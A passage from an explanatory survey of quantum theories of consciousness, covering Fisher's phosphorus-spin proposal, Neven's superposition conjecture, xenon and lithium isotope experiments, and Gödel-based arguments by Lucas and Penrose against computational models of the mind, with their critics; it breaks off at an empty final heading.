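Penrose's and Hameroff's positions both leave open the possibility of a conscious artefact. According to Hameroff's page, he suggested downloading consciousness into arrays of microtubules in his 1987 book *Ultimate Computing*, written before he met Penrose. Hameroff and Penrose also find it conceivable that creatures on the surface of a neutron star could have the kind of conscious events they describe. To be conscious, on their theory, an artificial device would have to keep a large, organised superposition isolated until it collapsed by itself, and then use the result. An ordinary computer,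 like a stone, would undergo only random collapses, which would have no connection to the information the computer was processing.

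## Proposals for quantum processing in the brain without new physics

Unlike Penrose, some scientists accept quantum mechanics as it stands and suggest that the brain uses it. Everything such a brain did would be computable, but a digital computer might be far too slow to do the same, while a quantum computer might be fast enough. The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a detailed mechanism by which neurons could process quantum information. Hartmut Neven of Google and eight colleagues claim that superposition itself gives rise to experience.

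### Fisher's phosphorus qubits

A qubit in the brain would have to survive in warm water full of moving charges. Fisher (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, started from this requirement and chose the spins of atomic nuclei, which interact very weakly with their surroundings. Unlike nuclei with higher spin, spin-1/2 nuclei don't respond to the electric fields of nearby charges, only to magnetic fields. Among the elements and ions most common in living things, only hydrogen and phosphorus have spin-1/2 nuclei, and Fisher chose the phosphorus nuclear spin as his qubit.

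Phosphorus moves around the body in phosphate ions. A free phosphate ion usually carries a hydrogen nucleus, which disturbs the phosphorus spin within about a second. Fisher therefore proposed that the qubits are stored in Posner molecules, clusters of nine calcium ions and six phosphates about a nanometre across. In these clusters calcium takes the place of the hydrogen, and nearly all calcium nuclei have no spin. The magnetic fields of nearby water molecules would turn the phosphorus spins about 10³ times a second, but the cluster tumbles about 10¹¹ times a second, so most of the disturbance averages out. Fisher estimated that the spins would stay coherent for

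10¹¹/(10³)² = 10⁵ seconds,

or about a day.

The entanglement would come from an enzyme that splits pyrophosphate, an ion containing two phosphorus atoms. In Fisher's model, the ion must rotate into position before the enzyme can split it. The two phosphorus nuclei are identical, so quantum mechanics ties their joint spin state to the ways the ion can rotate. In the entangled state (|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2, called the singlet, the amplitudes for turning clockwise and anticlockwise reinforce each other. In the other states they cancel, and the ion cannot turn. The enzyme therefore releases pairs of phosphates whose spins are entangled. If the two members of a pair end up in different Posner molecules, those molecules are also entangled.

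The clusters must then get into neurons. After a neuron releases glutamate, a common neurotransmitter, it takes back the membrane of the small sacs that held it, along with some of the surrounding fluid. Fisher suggests that this fluid contains Posner molecules, which break up when the inside of each sac turns acidic. A transport protein then moves the phosphates into the cell, where new clusters form. By Fisher's figures, free phosphates keep their coherence for only about a second, so the transfer must happen within that time.

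Inside the neuron, two clusters may meet and bind. Fisher gives each cluster a "pseudospin" of −1, 0 or 1, which describes how its nuclear spin state changes when the cluster rotates by a third of a turn. He calculates that two clusters can bind only if their pseudospins add to zero, so binding acts as a measurement. The bound pair stops rotating and dissolves more easily, releasing 18 calcium ions. The extra calcium can cause the neuron to release more glutamate, which makes the next neuron more likely to fire.

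Suppose cluster A is entangled with cluster A′, and B with B′. A and B enter one neuron, and A′ and B′ enter another. Whether A binds to B is then correlated with whether A′ binds to B′, so the activity of the two neurons is correlated without any signal passing between them.

Classical molecules carrying hidden labels, matched in pairs when the molecules formed, would produce exactly the same correlations as in this example. Fisher's formula for the joint probabilities contains only the squared sizes of the amplitudes, so it has no interference terms. To produce correlations that classical molecules could not, the neurons would have to measure the spins in more than one way, as Alice and Bob do in the CHSH game when they change their measurement angles. Fisher suggests that larger groups of clusters might allow complex quantum processing, but he does not identify a computation that the brain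 performs with them.

### How long the spins stay entangled

Player and Hore (2018), in *Posner qubits*, found that the phosphorus nuclei within a cluster disturb one another much more than the surrounding water disturbs them. They calculated that entanglement between two clusters could last at most about 37 minutes, even if the clusters were rigid, symmetrical and floating in pure water. Dissolved oxygen, changes of shape, the exchange of phosphates with the surroundings and the binding between clusters that Fisher's mechanism requires would all shorten that time.

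The interactions between the nuclei also spread the original correlation over all twelve spins in the two clusters. In Player and Hore's simulation, the two nuclei that start out entangled lose their entanglement within a second and regain it only occasionally. This does not refute Fisher's proposal, because his binding rule depends on the combined state of all six nuclei in a cluster, and entanglement among larger groups of spins might persist.

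A more serious problem is that his rule also requires the cluster to have threefold symmetry. Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues had found in earlier simulations that Posner molecules constantly change shape and mostly lack this symmetry. In *The Biological Qubit* (2022), they calculated how an entangled pair of nuclei would behave in 102 different structures. In 95% of them, the pair lost its entanglement in less than a second. The longest revival of entanglement came after 119 seconds. They also noted that nobody had unambiguously observed an isolated Posner molecule.

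A smaller cluster, with six calcium ions and four phosphates, kept a pair of spins entangled for much longer, hundreds of seconds, mainly because it contains fewer phosphorus nuclei to disturb them. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that neurons might use these smaller clusters instead. But no one had yet investigated whether the clusters occur in living tissue. They also lack Fisher's symmetry, so they would need another way to turn a spin state into a chemical signal.

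Even if Fisher is right, non-living hardware might also be able to do the processing. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) compares his proposal with the Kane quantum computer, a silicon design that also uses phosphorus nuclei as qubits. Engineers would control those qubits with applied fields and entangle them through electrons, without enzymes or calcium.

### Neven's conjecture

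Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, start from Penrose's idea but remove the role of gravity. They propose that a conscious moment occurs when a superposition forms, rather than when it collapses, as Penrose holds.

They object that linking experience with collapse causes problems for entangled qubits that are far apart. If measuring one qubit gave all of them an experience, a distant qubit's experience would instantly reveal the measurement, and people could use this to send messages faster than light. If only the first qubit measured had an experience, which one had it would depend on the observer's motion, because in relativity observers can disagree about the order of distant events. The argument about messages assumes that the distant system could report its experience, since an experience that had no effect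 on behaviour could not carry a message.

Neven and colleagues adopt Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which a superposition never collapses and each alternative continues in its own branch. In their proposal, if three qubits go from |000⟩ to |111⟩, no superposition forms and there is no experience. If they go from |000⟩ to a superposition of |100⟩, |010⟩ and |001⟩, each branch contains an experience of one of these patterns. Each group of entangled qubits has its own single experience. The researchers intend this to explain why sights and sounds belong to one experience, which Hameroff and Penrose also tried to explain with entanglement.

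Whether a state counts as a superposition depends on how we describe it. A spin pointing sideways is a superposition of up and down, but it is a definite state if we describe spins as pointing left or right. Neven and colleagues suggest that interactions between parts of a system determine which description is right. Their proposal implies that experience is extremely common, because superpositions form wherever particles interact, including inside the transistors of a laptop. They accept that there may be many very simple minds, but they conclude that Turing machines may never become conscious and that consciousness needs a quantum Turing machine. To reconcile these claims, they would have to say that a laptop's particles have experiences but that its program does not organise them into a mind.

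Neven and colleagues consider entangling a person's brain with a quantum computer the decisive test. The combined system would have many more possible states than the brain alone, and they predict that the person would report a richer experience. No existing brain–computer interface can entangle the two, and no one knows which part of the brain to connect.

Even if the technology existed, the result would be hard to interpret. Entanglement alone cannot change the probability of anything a volunteer says, by the same rule that stops Alice and Bob from sending messages. Interaction between the brain and the chip could change that probability, but so could any new input to the brain, whatever theory of consciousness is true. The volunteers' own experience might convince them, but their reports would not show other people that superposition was the cause.

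Neven and colleagues propose a preparatory experiment that avoids this problem. It would connect two qubits to the same piece of biological material, such as a microtubule or a single nerve cell, while preventing them from interacting directly. If the qubits became entangled, the material between them must have behaved quantum mechanically. A positive result would show that living material can carry entanglement, but not that the brain uses it or that it produces experience.

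### A claim from brain scans

In discussing this method, Neven and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez, who believed they might already have detected entanglement produced by the brain. They scanned volunteers with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which measures the spins of hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water. Using pulses designed to suppress the ordinary signal, they found bursts of signal that coincided with the heartbeat and seemed to depend on whether the volunteer was awake. They could not match the bursts to any known classical MRI signal, and argued that some process in the brain had entangled the nuclei and must therefore be non-classical itself.

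This conclusion requires the nuclei to have been entangled, but in a scanner their spins are almost completely random. At body temperature and a typical field of three tesla, the excess of spins aligned with the field is only about one in 100,000. No sequence of pulses can entangle a pair of spins in a state this random. Signals of the general kind used in the experiment also occur in plain water, where classical magnetism can explain them.

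Even if some larger group of nuclei was entangled, an unknown brain process need not have caused it. Hydrogen nuclei act on one another magnetically and could become entangled that way. Neven's preparatory experiment excludes direct interaction for this reason. An MRI signal could also follow the heartbeat for a more ordinary reason, since each beat moves blood and tissue.

### Xenon isotopes and anaesthesia

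Comparing isotopes is a simpler way to look for effects of nuclear spin. Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons and electrons, so their chemistry is almost identical, but their different numbers of neutrons can give them different spins. They also differ in mass, which affects how fast atoms move and vibrate, so a difference in the effects of two isotopes may be due to mass rather than spin.

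Xenon is a good test case because it is an anaesthetic that rarely reacts chemically, and its isotopes differ little in mass. Li, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, randomly divided 80 male mice into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different isotope. They laid each mouse on its back and recorded whether it turned over within ten seconds. The ED50 is the concentration at which half the mice fail to do so. Xenon is a weak anaesthetic, so the mice also breathed 0.5% isoflurane, a stronger one. The researchers then calculated what the ED50 of xenon alone would be.

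| Isotope | Nuclear spin | ED50 with isoflurane | Calculated ED50 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% | 105 ± 7% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% | 99 ± 5% |
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% | 70 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% | 72 ± 5% |

The isotopes with spin required about 45% more gas, making them about 30% less potent. Mass probably doesn't explain this, because the large difference in potency is between xenon-131 and xenon-132, whose masses differ by less than 1%. Li and colleagues also calculated that all four isotopes have the same polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts the atom's electrons. They suggest that nuclei with spin take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract the anaesthetic. Neven and colleagues similarly suggest that these nuclei add qubits to the brain's superpositions.

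The evidence is weaker than it looks in the last column. The values there are about 4.6 times the measured ones, but their margins of error are unchanged, when they should have grown by the same factor. If the effects of the two drugs simply add, the calculation also implies that isoflurane supplied nearly four-fifths of the anaesthetic dose, so a small error in its share would greatly change the values for xenon.

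Neven himself told the journalist George Musser that the result "may just be wrong". Musser (2024) reports in *The quantum mind* that in 2017 a team including Neven altered neurotransmitters to give their nuclei spin and found no difference in how they acted. In *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, Wang and Ozturk (May 2026) still made their own explanation conditional on others reproducing the xenon result.

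### Spin effects without quantum consciousness

Nuclear spin could change xenon's potency even if consciousness had nothing to do with superposition. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* (Smith, Zadeh-Haghighi and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a chemical reaction at xenon's target briefly leaves two electrons unpaired, with their spins entangled. The magnetism of a nearby xenon nucleus would change the state of the electron pair and so the products of the reaction. Some migrating birds may sense the Earth's magnetic field in a similar way. *Magnetic field effects in biology* describes some indirect support from an experiment in which Luca Turin and colleagues detected electron spin signals in fruit flies anaesthetised with xenon.

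Wang and Ozturk object that the bird mechanism needs light to create the electron pairs, and that nobody has found such pairs where xenon binds. They suggest instead that spin affects how easily xenon reaches its target. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. Electrons with one direction of spin pass through such molecules more easily than electrons with the other. If something similar happens to xenon nuclei, isotopes with spin could reach a lower concentration inside a receptor.

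Their model reproduces an ED50 about 50% higher for xenon with spin than for xenon without it, but this is limited support because they chose some of the model's values to fit the mouse data. They also assume that spin changes the atom's energy by 50 thousandths of an electronvolt, and the difference in potency disappears below about 20 thousandths. They took this range from measurements of electrons, but a nucleus is about a thousand times less magnetic than an electron. Neither of these explanations requires entanglement between neurons or any quantum computation.

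### Lithium and calcium isotopes

Fisher suggested that lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, might work by entering Posner molecules and disturbing the phosphorus spins. If so, lithium-6 and lithium-7 should have different effects, because their nuclei have different spins. He cited a 1986 experiment in which rats fed lithium-6 were unusually alert and rats fed lithium-7 were unusually sluggish.

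Delacour, Deline and colleagues (2025), in *Isotope-specific lithium bioactivity*, review this and other rodent experiments. When researchers gave rats the isotopes by injection or in drinking water, the groups differed in nest building, grooming and care of their young. In another experiment, rats ate controlled amounts of lithium and then received ketamine, which makes them hyperactive. Lithium-6 reduced the hyperactivity more strongly and for longer than lithium-7, although blood levels were similar. Lithium-6 was also slightly more poisonous to mice.

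The difference in mass is a much stronger alternative explanation for lithium than for xenon, since lithium-7 is about 17% heavier than lithium-6. The two isotopes move through water at different speeds, and one study found that the cerebral cortex of rats took up about 1.5 times as much lithium-6 as lithium-7. Rats with the same lithium levels in their blood may therefore have had different amounts in their brains.

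Some experiments on parts of cells avoid this difficulty. Deline and colleagues, in *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution*, tested mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. The two isotopes had different effects on how much calcium the mitochondria could hold, even though the mitochondria took up both equally. Mitochondria store calcium as a gel-like calcium phosphate, which may be built from Posner molecules. Delacour and colleagues report that lithium also enters this material in the test tube, and that the material's clusters form differently with the two isotopes.

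In the 2023 study, Deline and colleagues inferred that spin is probably responsible, because they considered mass an unlikely cause. The 2025 review, which shares some of its authors, rightly leaves both possibilities open, since nobody knows the physical mechanism. Lithium-7 had the larger effect on mitochondria, but lithium-6 had the larger effect on hyperactivity. Researchers have yet to test whether the change in mitochondria alters signalling in living neurons.

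An experiment with calcium isotopes counts against Fisher's proposal. He suggested that calcium-43, which has a large nuclear spin, might harm mice or rats by disturbing the phosphorus qubits. *Quantum theories of consciousness* describes how researchers deepened anaesthesia in mice by lowering the calcium in their brains. Injecting either calcium-43 or calcium-40, which has no nuclear spin, reversed the effect, with no significant difference between the two. The experiment measured only the depth of anaesthesia, so it does not exclude slower effects on behaviour.

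### Replications that could decide between the explanations

The mouse experiment needs a larger, blinded repeat. Adding xenon-130 would help to separate the effects of spin and mass, because it has no spin but its mass lies between those of the two isotopes with spin. Its ED50 with isoflurane should be about 22%, like that of the isotopes with spin, if mass matters, and about 15%, like that of xenon-132, if spin matters. The team should also check each gas for impurities and repeat the test with a second supply, since enriched isotopes come in separate batches. Testing xenon without isoflurane would require a pressure chamber, because an ED50 near 100% leaves no room for oxygen at normal pressure.

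Neven and colleagues plan to test the isotopes on brain organoids, which are small lab-grown balls of human neurons, and to measure the pressure at which each isotope stops fruit flies from moving. Flies are cheap enough to use in large numbers. Wang and Ozturk propose the simpler tests of measuring how well each isotope dissolves in oil and how strongly it blocks its main receptor. If the isotopes differ in either property, they could differ as anaesthetics simply because more of one reaches the target or because it blocks the target more strongly, whatever consciousness depends on.

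Lithium has only two stable isotopes, so researchers cannot use a third to distinguish the effects of nuclear spin from those of mass. They could instead apply magnetic fields tuned to the lithium nuclei, which should alter an effect caused by spin but not one caused by mass. They would also need to measure lithium in the brain, not just the blood.

Fisher suggests testing his own proposal by directly measuring how long phosphorus spins stay coherent in Posner molecules. He also suggests dividing a solution of entangled Posner molecules between two containers and looking for correlated flashes from a dye that lights up when calcium is released. Correlated flashes alone would not demonstrate entanglement, since classical molecules with matching labels could also produce them. The experimenters would have to vary the measurement in each container and find correlations stronger than any classical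 plan allows, as in the CHSH game.

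## Does Gödel's theorem show that human reasoning is not computable?

Unlike Fisher and Neven's group, Penrose looks for new physics, because he believes that no Turing machine could match a mathematician's understanding. His argument relies on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher John Lucas used them before Penrose, in 1961, to argue against machine models of the mind. Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from them.

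### The two incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference stated precisely enough that a computer could check whether any list of sentences is a proof. A program can therefore print all the system's theorems one after another. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe addition, multiplication and mathematical induction for the whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

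Let F be any formal system that includes PA.

1. First incompleteness theorem: if F is consistent, there is a sentence of arithmetic that F can neither prove nor disprove.
2. Second incompleteness theorem: if F is consistent, F cannot prove Con(F), the sentence of arithmetic that expresses F's consistency.

Gödel represented sentences and proofs by numbers, which turns statements about what F proves into statements of arithmetic. He then constructed a sentence G(F) that is true exactly when F does not prove it. Suppose that F did prove G(F). F could check the proof by a finite calculation, and so prove that G(F) has a proof, which amounts to the negation of G(F). A consistent system cannot prove both. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true. (To show that F doesn't prove the negation either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser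 later avoided this by choosing a different sentence.)

This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which it cannot do. A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is the second theorem.

Any truth that either theorem shows to be unprovable in one system can be proved in another. For example, a stronger system that also deals with sets of numbers can prove that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. That system cannot prove its own consistency, but a still stronger system can prove it consistent.

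G(F) and Con(F) are both P-sentences, Penrose's term for statements that a particular computation never halts. So is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because a program could search for an exception and halt if it found one. If a P-sentence is false, its computation halts after finitely many steps, and those steps can be written out as a proof in PA that the sentence is false. A consistent system that includes PA therefore never proves a false P-sentence.

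### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel distinguished between what a formal system proves, what is true, and what the human mind could prove in principle. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) calls these F, T and K. K is an idealisation that ignores limits of memory, attention and lifespan, and it contains only truths. Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human could solve, or both.

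To see why, suppose that some machine matches the mind, so that K is exactly what a formal system F proves. F is consistent because K contains only truths, so F does not prove the true sentence G(F). G(F) is therefore not in K, and neither is its negation, which is false. So no human could ever prove or disprove G(F). The two claims could also both be true.

Gödel thought either claim would count against materialism. The brain appears to be a finite machine made of neurons, so a mind that surpassed every machine would seem to be more than a brain. And if we could never solve certain mathematical problems, he argued, mathematics could not be our creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. The second inference is weak, since people invented chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Penrose avoids the first by denying that the brain's physics is computable.

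Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not claim to have proved this. He accepted that a machine might match our mathematical abilities exactly, as long as we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct.

### Lucas's argument and Penrose's first argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed to prove the conclusion that Gödel only believed. His argument has five steps.

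1. A machine has a definite number of basic operations and initial assumptions, so the arithmetic it produces corresponds to the theorems of a formal system.
2. If this system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence as a truth.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
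5. The same reasoning works against every machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

Alan Turing had already objected that beating one machine is a petty triumph, because nobody could beat all machines at once. Lucas replies that a mechanist, someone who thinks a machine could match the mind, has to name a particular machine, and Lucas then needs to beat only that one. If the mechanist improves the machine, Lucas finds the Gödel sentence of the new version.

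The mechanist could also program the machine to add its own Gödel sentence as an axiom, then the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on for ever. Lucas correctly answers that a finite rule describes this whole infinite series, so the resulting system has a Gödel sentence too. But the process can continue beyond the infinite series, through stages that become harder to describe. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, notes that no algorithm can specify all of these stages. To continue, a person has to recognise that a complicated description picks out a further stage, and Lucas gives no reason to think that people can always do this. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, suspects that people eventually reach a stage they cannot recognise.

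Penrose's first argument uses computations instead of sentences.

1. Suppose that mathematicians use a procedure A to establish that computations never halt, and that they know A is sound. When A halts on a question about a computation, that computation really does run for ever.
2. List all the programs that take one number as input. Using A to ask whether the nth program runs for ever on input n is itself a computation with one input, n. It therefore appears somewhere in the list, say in position k.
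3. When n is k, A is examining its own run. If the run halted, A would have wrongly established that it never halts. Since A is sound, the run never halts.
4. The mathematicians can follow this reasoning, so they know that the run never halts, although A never establishes it.
5. So A does not include all their methods. Whatever mathematicians use, it is not an algorithm that they can know to be sound.
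6. But mathematicians can understand their own methods of proof and see that they are sound. These methods are therefore not an algorithm.

Feferman found several technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel. Penrose had used "sound" sometimes for correctness about P-sentences and sometimes for correctness about all arithmetic. He had also mistaken the statement "the system is omega-consistent" for a P-sentence; omega-consistency is a stronger condition than consistency. He also wrongly claimed that adding G(F) to a consistent system F always leaves it consistent. Feferman's counterexample is the system F consisting of PA and the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". F is consistent because PA cannot refute that axiom. But G(F) implies that F is consistent, and therefore that PA is consistent, which contradicts the axiom.

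Penrose (1996), in *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, accepted these corrections. He and Feferman agree that the corrections do not affect his main argument. That argument requires soundness only for P-sentences, which is equivalent to consistency for a system that includes PA. Feferman also finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thinks Gödel's theorem adds nothing to the case against it.

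### How could we know that the system is consistent?

The third step in Lucas's argument is the weakest. Gödel's reasoning shows that G(F) is true if F is consistent, but, as Putnam objected in 1960, the machine can also prove this conditional. To do better than the machine, a person must know that F is consistent.

It can be very hard to know whether a system is consistent. Koellner considers the system formed by adding the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture still unproved when he wrote, to PA. The hypothesis can be expressed as a P-sentence, so if it is false, PA can refute it and the combined system is inconsistent. If it is true, the system is consistent. Knowing whether this one system is consistent therefore means knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Knowing the same about every system would mean being able to decide every P-sentence. No machine can do that, so an argument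 that starts by assuming people can do it has already assumed its conclusion.

Lucas admits that there is no absolute proof of the machine's consistency. He replies that people are consistent in the sense that matters, because they give up contradictions when they notice them, so a machine that matched a mind would be consistent too. But this reply works only if he knows that the machine matches his mind, which is what he is trying to disprove.

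In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that a person may be a machine but unable to know which one, a possibility Gödel had already considered. The logician William Reinhardt later made this precise using a formal theory that Koellner calls EAT. It contains the axioms of arithmetic, rules for truth, and strong assumptions about what an ideal mathematician can prove. This mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic and everything that follows by simple inference from what she knows. She is never wrong, and when she knows something she knows that she knows it. Koellner thinks these assumptions are far too generous, since some logical truths contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. But he grants them because they make it easier to argue that the mind surpasses every machine.

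Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. Three versions of mechanism have different fates.

| Claim | Result in EAT |
|---|---|
| Some machine has the same mathematical output as the ideal mathematician. | The axioms cannot refute it (Reinhardt). |
| The ideal mathematician knows that some machine has the same output as she does. | The axioms cannot refute it (Timothy Carlson). |
| There is a particular machine that the ideal mathematician knows has the same output as she does. | The axioms refute it (Reinhardt). |

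The last two claims are easy to confuse. I can know that some ticket will win a lottery without knowing which one. Similarly, the ideal mathematician could know that she is equivalent to some machine without knowing which one.

Koellner concludes that Lucas's claim does not follow from the assumptions of EAT alone. EAT seems to include everything Lucas and the early Penrose assume, so they would need a further premise. Penrose supplies one by claiming that mathematicians can see that their own methods are sound. His critics deny this because mathematicians make mistakes and because the procedures in their brains may be too complicated to understand.

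### Mistakes and corrections

Mathematicians sometimes accept errors. For eleven years they accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Gottlob Frege based a theory of sets on axioms from which Bertrand Russell later derived a contradiction. If people are not fully consistent, a machine that copies them need not be consistent either, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to an inconsistent machine.

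Penrose replies that such errors are correctable. His argument concerns the proofs that people could in principle recognise as correct, given enough time, and he restricts it to P-sentences to avoid disputes about infinite sets. He thinks that if this ideal reasoning were unsound, science would collapse along with mathematics. But science probably relies on much weaker reasoning. Feferman reports that all scientifically applicable mathematics seems to fit in a system whose consistency follows from the consistency of PA. An error in reasoning about far stronger systems could therefore leave science unharmed.

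A second problem is that no actual brain attains the ideal. Penrose recognises this and asks how computational creatures could approach a standard that is beyond computation. An ordinary program can do something similar if it can retract earlier answers. For one program after another, it provisionally records the claim that the program never halts, while running all of them a few steps at a time. Whenever one halts, it withdraws the corresponding claim. It eventually withdraws every false claim and keeps every true one, although no program can list exactly the true ones. So reasoning that corrects its errors may approach a non-computable ideal even though every step is computable.

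The program cannot determine which of its claims are final, whereas Penrose says that mathematicians can normally tell whether an argument is correct. The difference is real, because a proof supports a claim much better than the absence of a counterexample does. But Penrose's argument requires more than normally being able to tell, and Kempe's proof shows how convincing a mistaken argument can be.

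Lucas discusses an earlier suggestion of this kind, a machine that adopts unproved statements and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. He replies that the machine still follows rules, so Gödel's method applies to it. Gödel's original theorem doesn't apply to the statements the machine finally keeps, because there may be no program that lists exactly those statements. But *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) proves versions of both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems for systems that revise their output. Lucas was therefore right that self-correction does not remove incompleteness, but his opponent can still accept, as the paper suggests, that human reason has an absolute limit.

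### A system too complex to recognise

Chalmers accepts that human reasoning may be fundamentally sound, but doubts that we could tell by examining a formal system that captured it. Penrose argued that we could, because the system would consist of axioms we find true and rules we find valid. Chalmers points out that the system might instead be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a sentence and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid.

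Brain research might reveal which program we run. From this discovery and our confidence in our own reasoning, we could then infer that the program is consistent. But as Chalmers says, this inference would use information from outside the program. A system can, without contradiction, learn from observation something it could not prove by its own methods.

Penrose responds that his argument is about the methods that mathematicians share, not the private algorithm of one person's brain. He finds it implausible that mathematicians blindly follow an algorithm they cannot understand, because they seem to be following ideas. He also doubts that natural selection could have produced such an algorithm, because it would have to handle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks selection favoured a general ability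 to understand, which he believes is not computable.

The appeal to evolution does not favour Penrose's view. A general ability to use language, form abstractions and check one's reasoning could have helped our ancestors and later made set theory possible, whether or not that ability was computable. A person can also understand every line of a proof without knowing how their brain came up with it or judged it to be valid.

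Penrose also considers robots that become mathematicians through learning and artificial evolution. Their final programs might be impossible to understand, but people would know the procedures that produced them and could use these to construct a formal system equivalent to the robots. This answers the objection that we could never write the system down, but knowing how a system arose does not show that it is sound. The developers of today's AI mathematicians know how they trained their systems, but cannot infer from this that the systems will never assert a falsehood.

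### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose also gave an argument that does not require anyone to inspect a system F and see that it is sound. "I am F" is his shorthand for the claim that F captures every method of proof humans could in principle use.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be the system formed by adding the statement "I am F" to F. F′ is sound too, because the added statement is true.
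3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If F captures all my methods, F can prove this conditional too. F′ also contains the statement "I am F", so F′ proves G(F′).
5. This contradicts step 3, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Lucas needed to know that the machine matched his mind before he could infer that it was consistent. Penrose only supposes that his mind matches a formal system F, and derives a contradiction. Chalmers finds this argument much more interesting than the first, but his version of it assumes that I know I am F, so it would show only that we could never discover which system we are. Penrose insists that supposing "I am F" is enough, which would rule out every system that we could specify.

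Chalmers's main objection, developed with help from Daryl McCullough, is that the premise about soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. Suppose I am certain that the beliefs I am certain of never lead to a contradiction. Suppose also that I can make simple inferences, that when I believe something I believe that I believe it, and that I know both of these facts about myself. Gödel's method then gives a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S".

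If I believed S, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe that I do not believe it, because S implies this, so my beliefs would be contradictory. I am certain that they are not, so I conclude that I do not believe S. But this conclusion is equivalent to S, so I now believe S and can see that I do, which contradicts my conclusion.

This derivation doesn't assume that my reasoning is computable, so Chalmers thinks Penrose blames the wrong premise. In his view, we should give up the claim that we know for certain that we are sound, and we can then keep the claim that we are equivalent to a formal system.

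Penrose replies that the paradox disappears if we limit the sentences that a reasoner may assert. He imagines a non-computable being that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else. The being can privately consider that it is always right. The troublesome sentence S is not a P-sentence for such a being, so the being never has to assert or deny S. Penrose says his own argument uses only P-sentences and so avoids the contradiction.

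The example shows that a non-computable reasoner could trust itself without contradiction, but not that people are such reasoners. The imaginary being is right by definition, whereas people have to judge their methods by using those same methods. A machine's consistency, unlike the imaginary being's, is a P-sentence, and by the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine can't prove its own consistency. If we are machines, our confidence that we are sound may be reasonable, but it isn't a proof.

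### Formal versions of the second argument

Penrose's second argument applies the ideas of truth and provability to statements that already contain them. This is risky because an unrestricted notion of truth allows sentences such as "this sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or false. Shapiro (2003) argues in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* that Penrose's reasoning seems to need unrestricted notions of both truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either make the reasoning invalid or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

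Gödel had hoped that solving such paradoxes would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested this hope with a system called DTK, in which statements about truth and absolute provability can themselves be called true or absolutely provable. He proved that Gödel's disjunction, which says that the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are absolutely unsolvable, holds in DTK, but that Penrose's argument is invalid there. DTK can neither prove nor refute either part of the disjunction. Adding stronger principles about absolute provability doesn't change these results, and Koellner gives reasons to expect that other plausible theories of truth would not settle the question either.

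He objects to two steps in which Penrose derives a statement and then calls it true or provable. In DTK, these statements are indeterminate (they have no definite truth value), so the steps are not allowed. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, reply that the steps become legitimate if we interpret the statements as being about ordinary arithmetic, which is close to Penrose's own restriction to P-sentences. They still find the repaired argument partly inconclusive.

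Stern (2018), in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, reaches a similar result by a different method. He shows that no consistent theory can formalise the argument in a straightforward way. He also constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy does produce a sound argument, but he finds it unconvincing because it depends on a pathological feature of the theory. These results show that a successful version of Penrose's argument would need a premise stronger than the ordinary principles of truth and proof. Nobody has yet found such a premise that a mechanist would have to accept, but none of this proves that the mind is a machine.

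### Could evidence decide the question?

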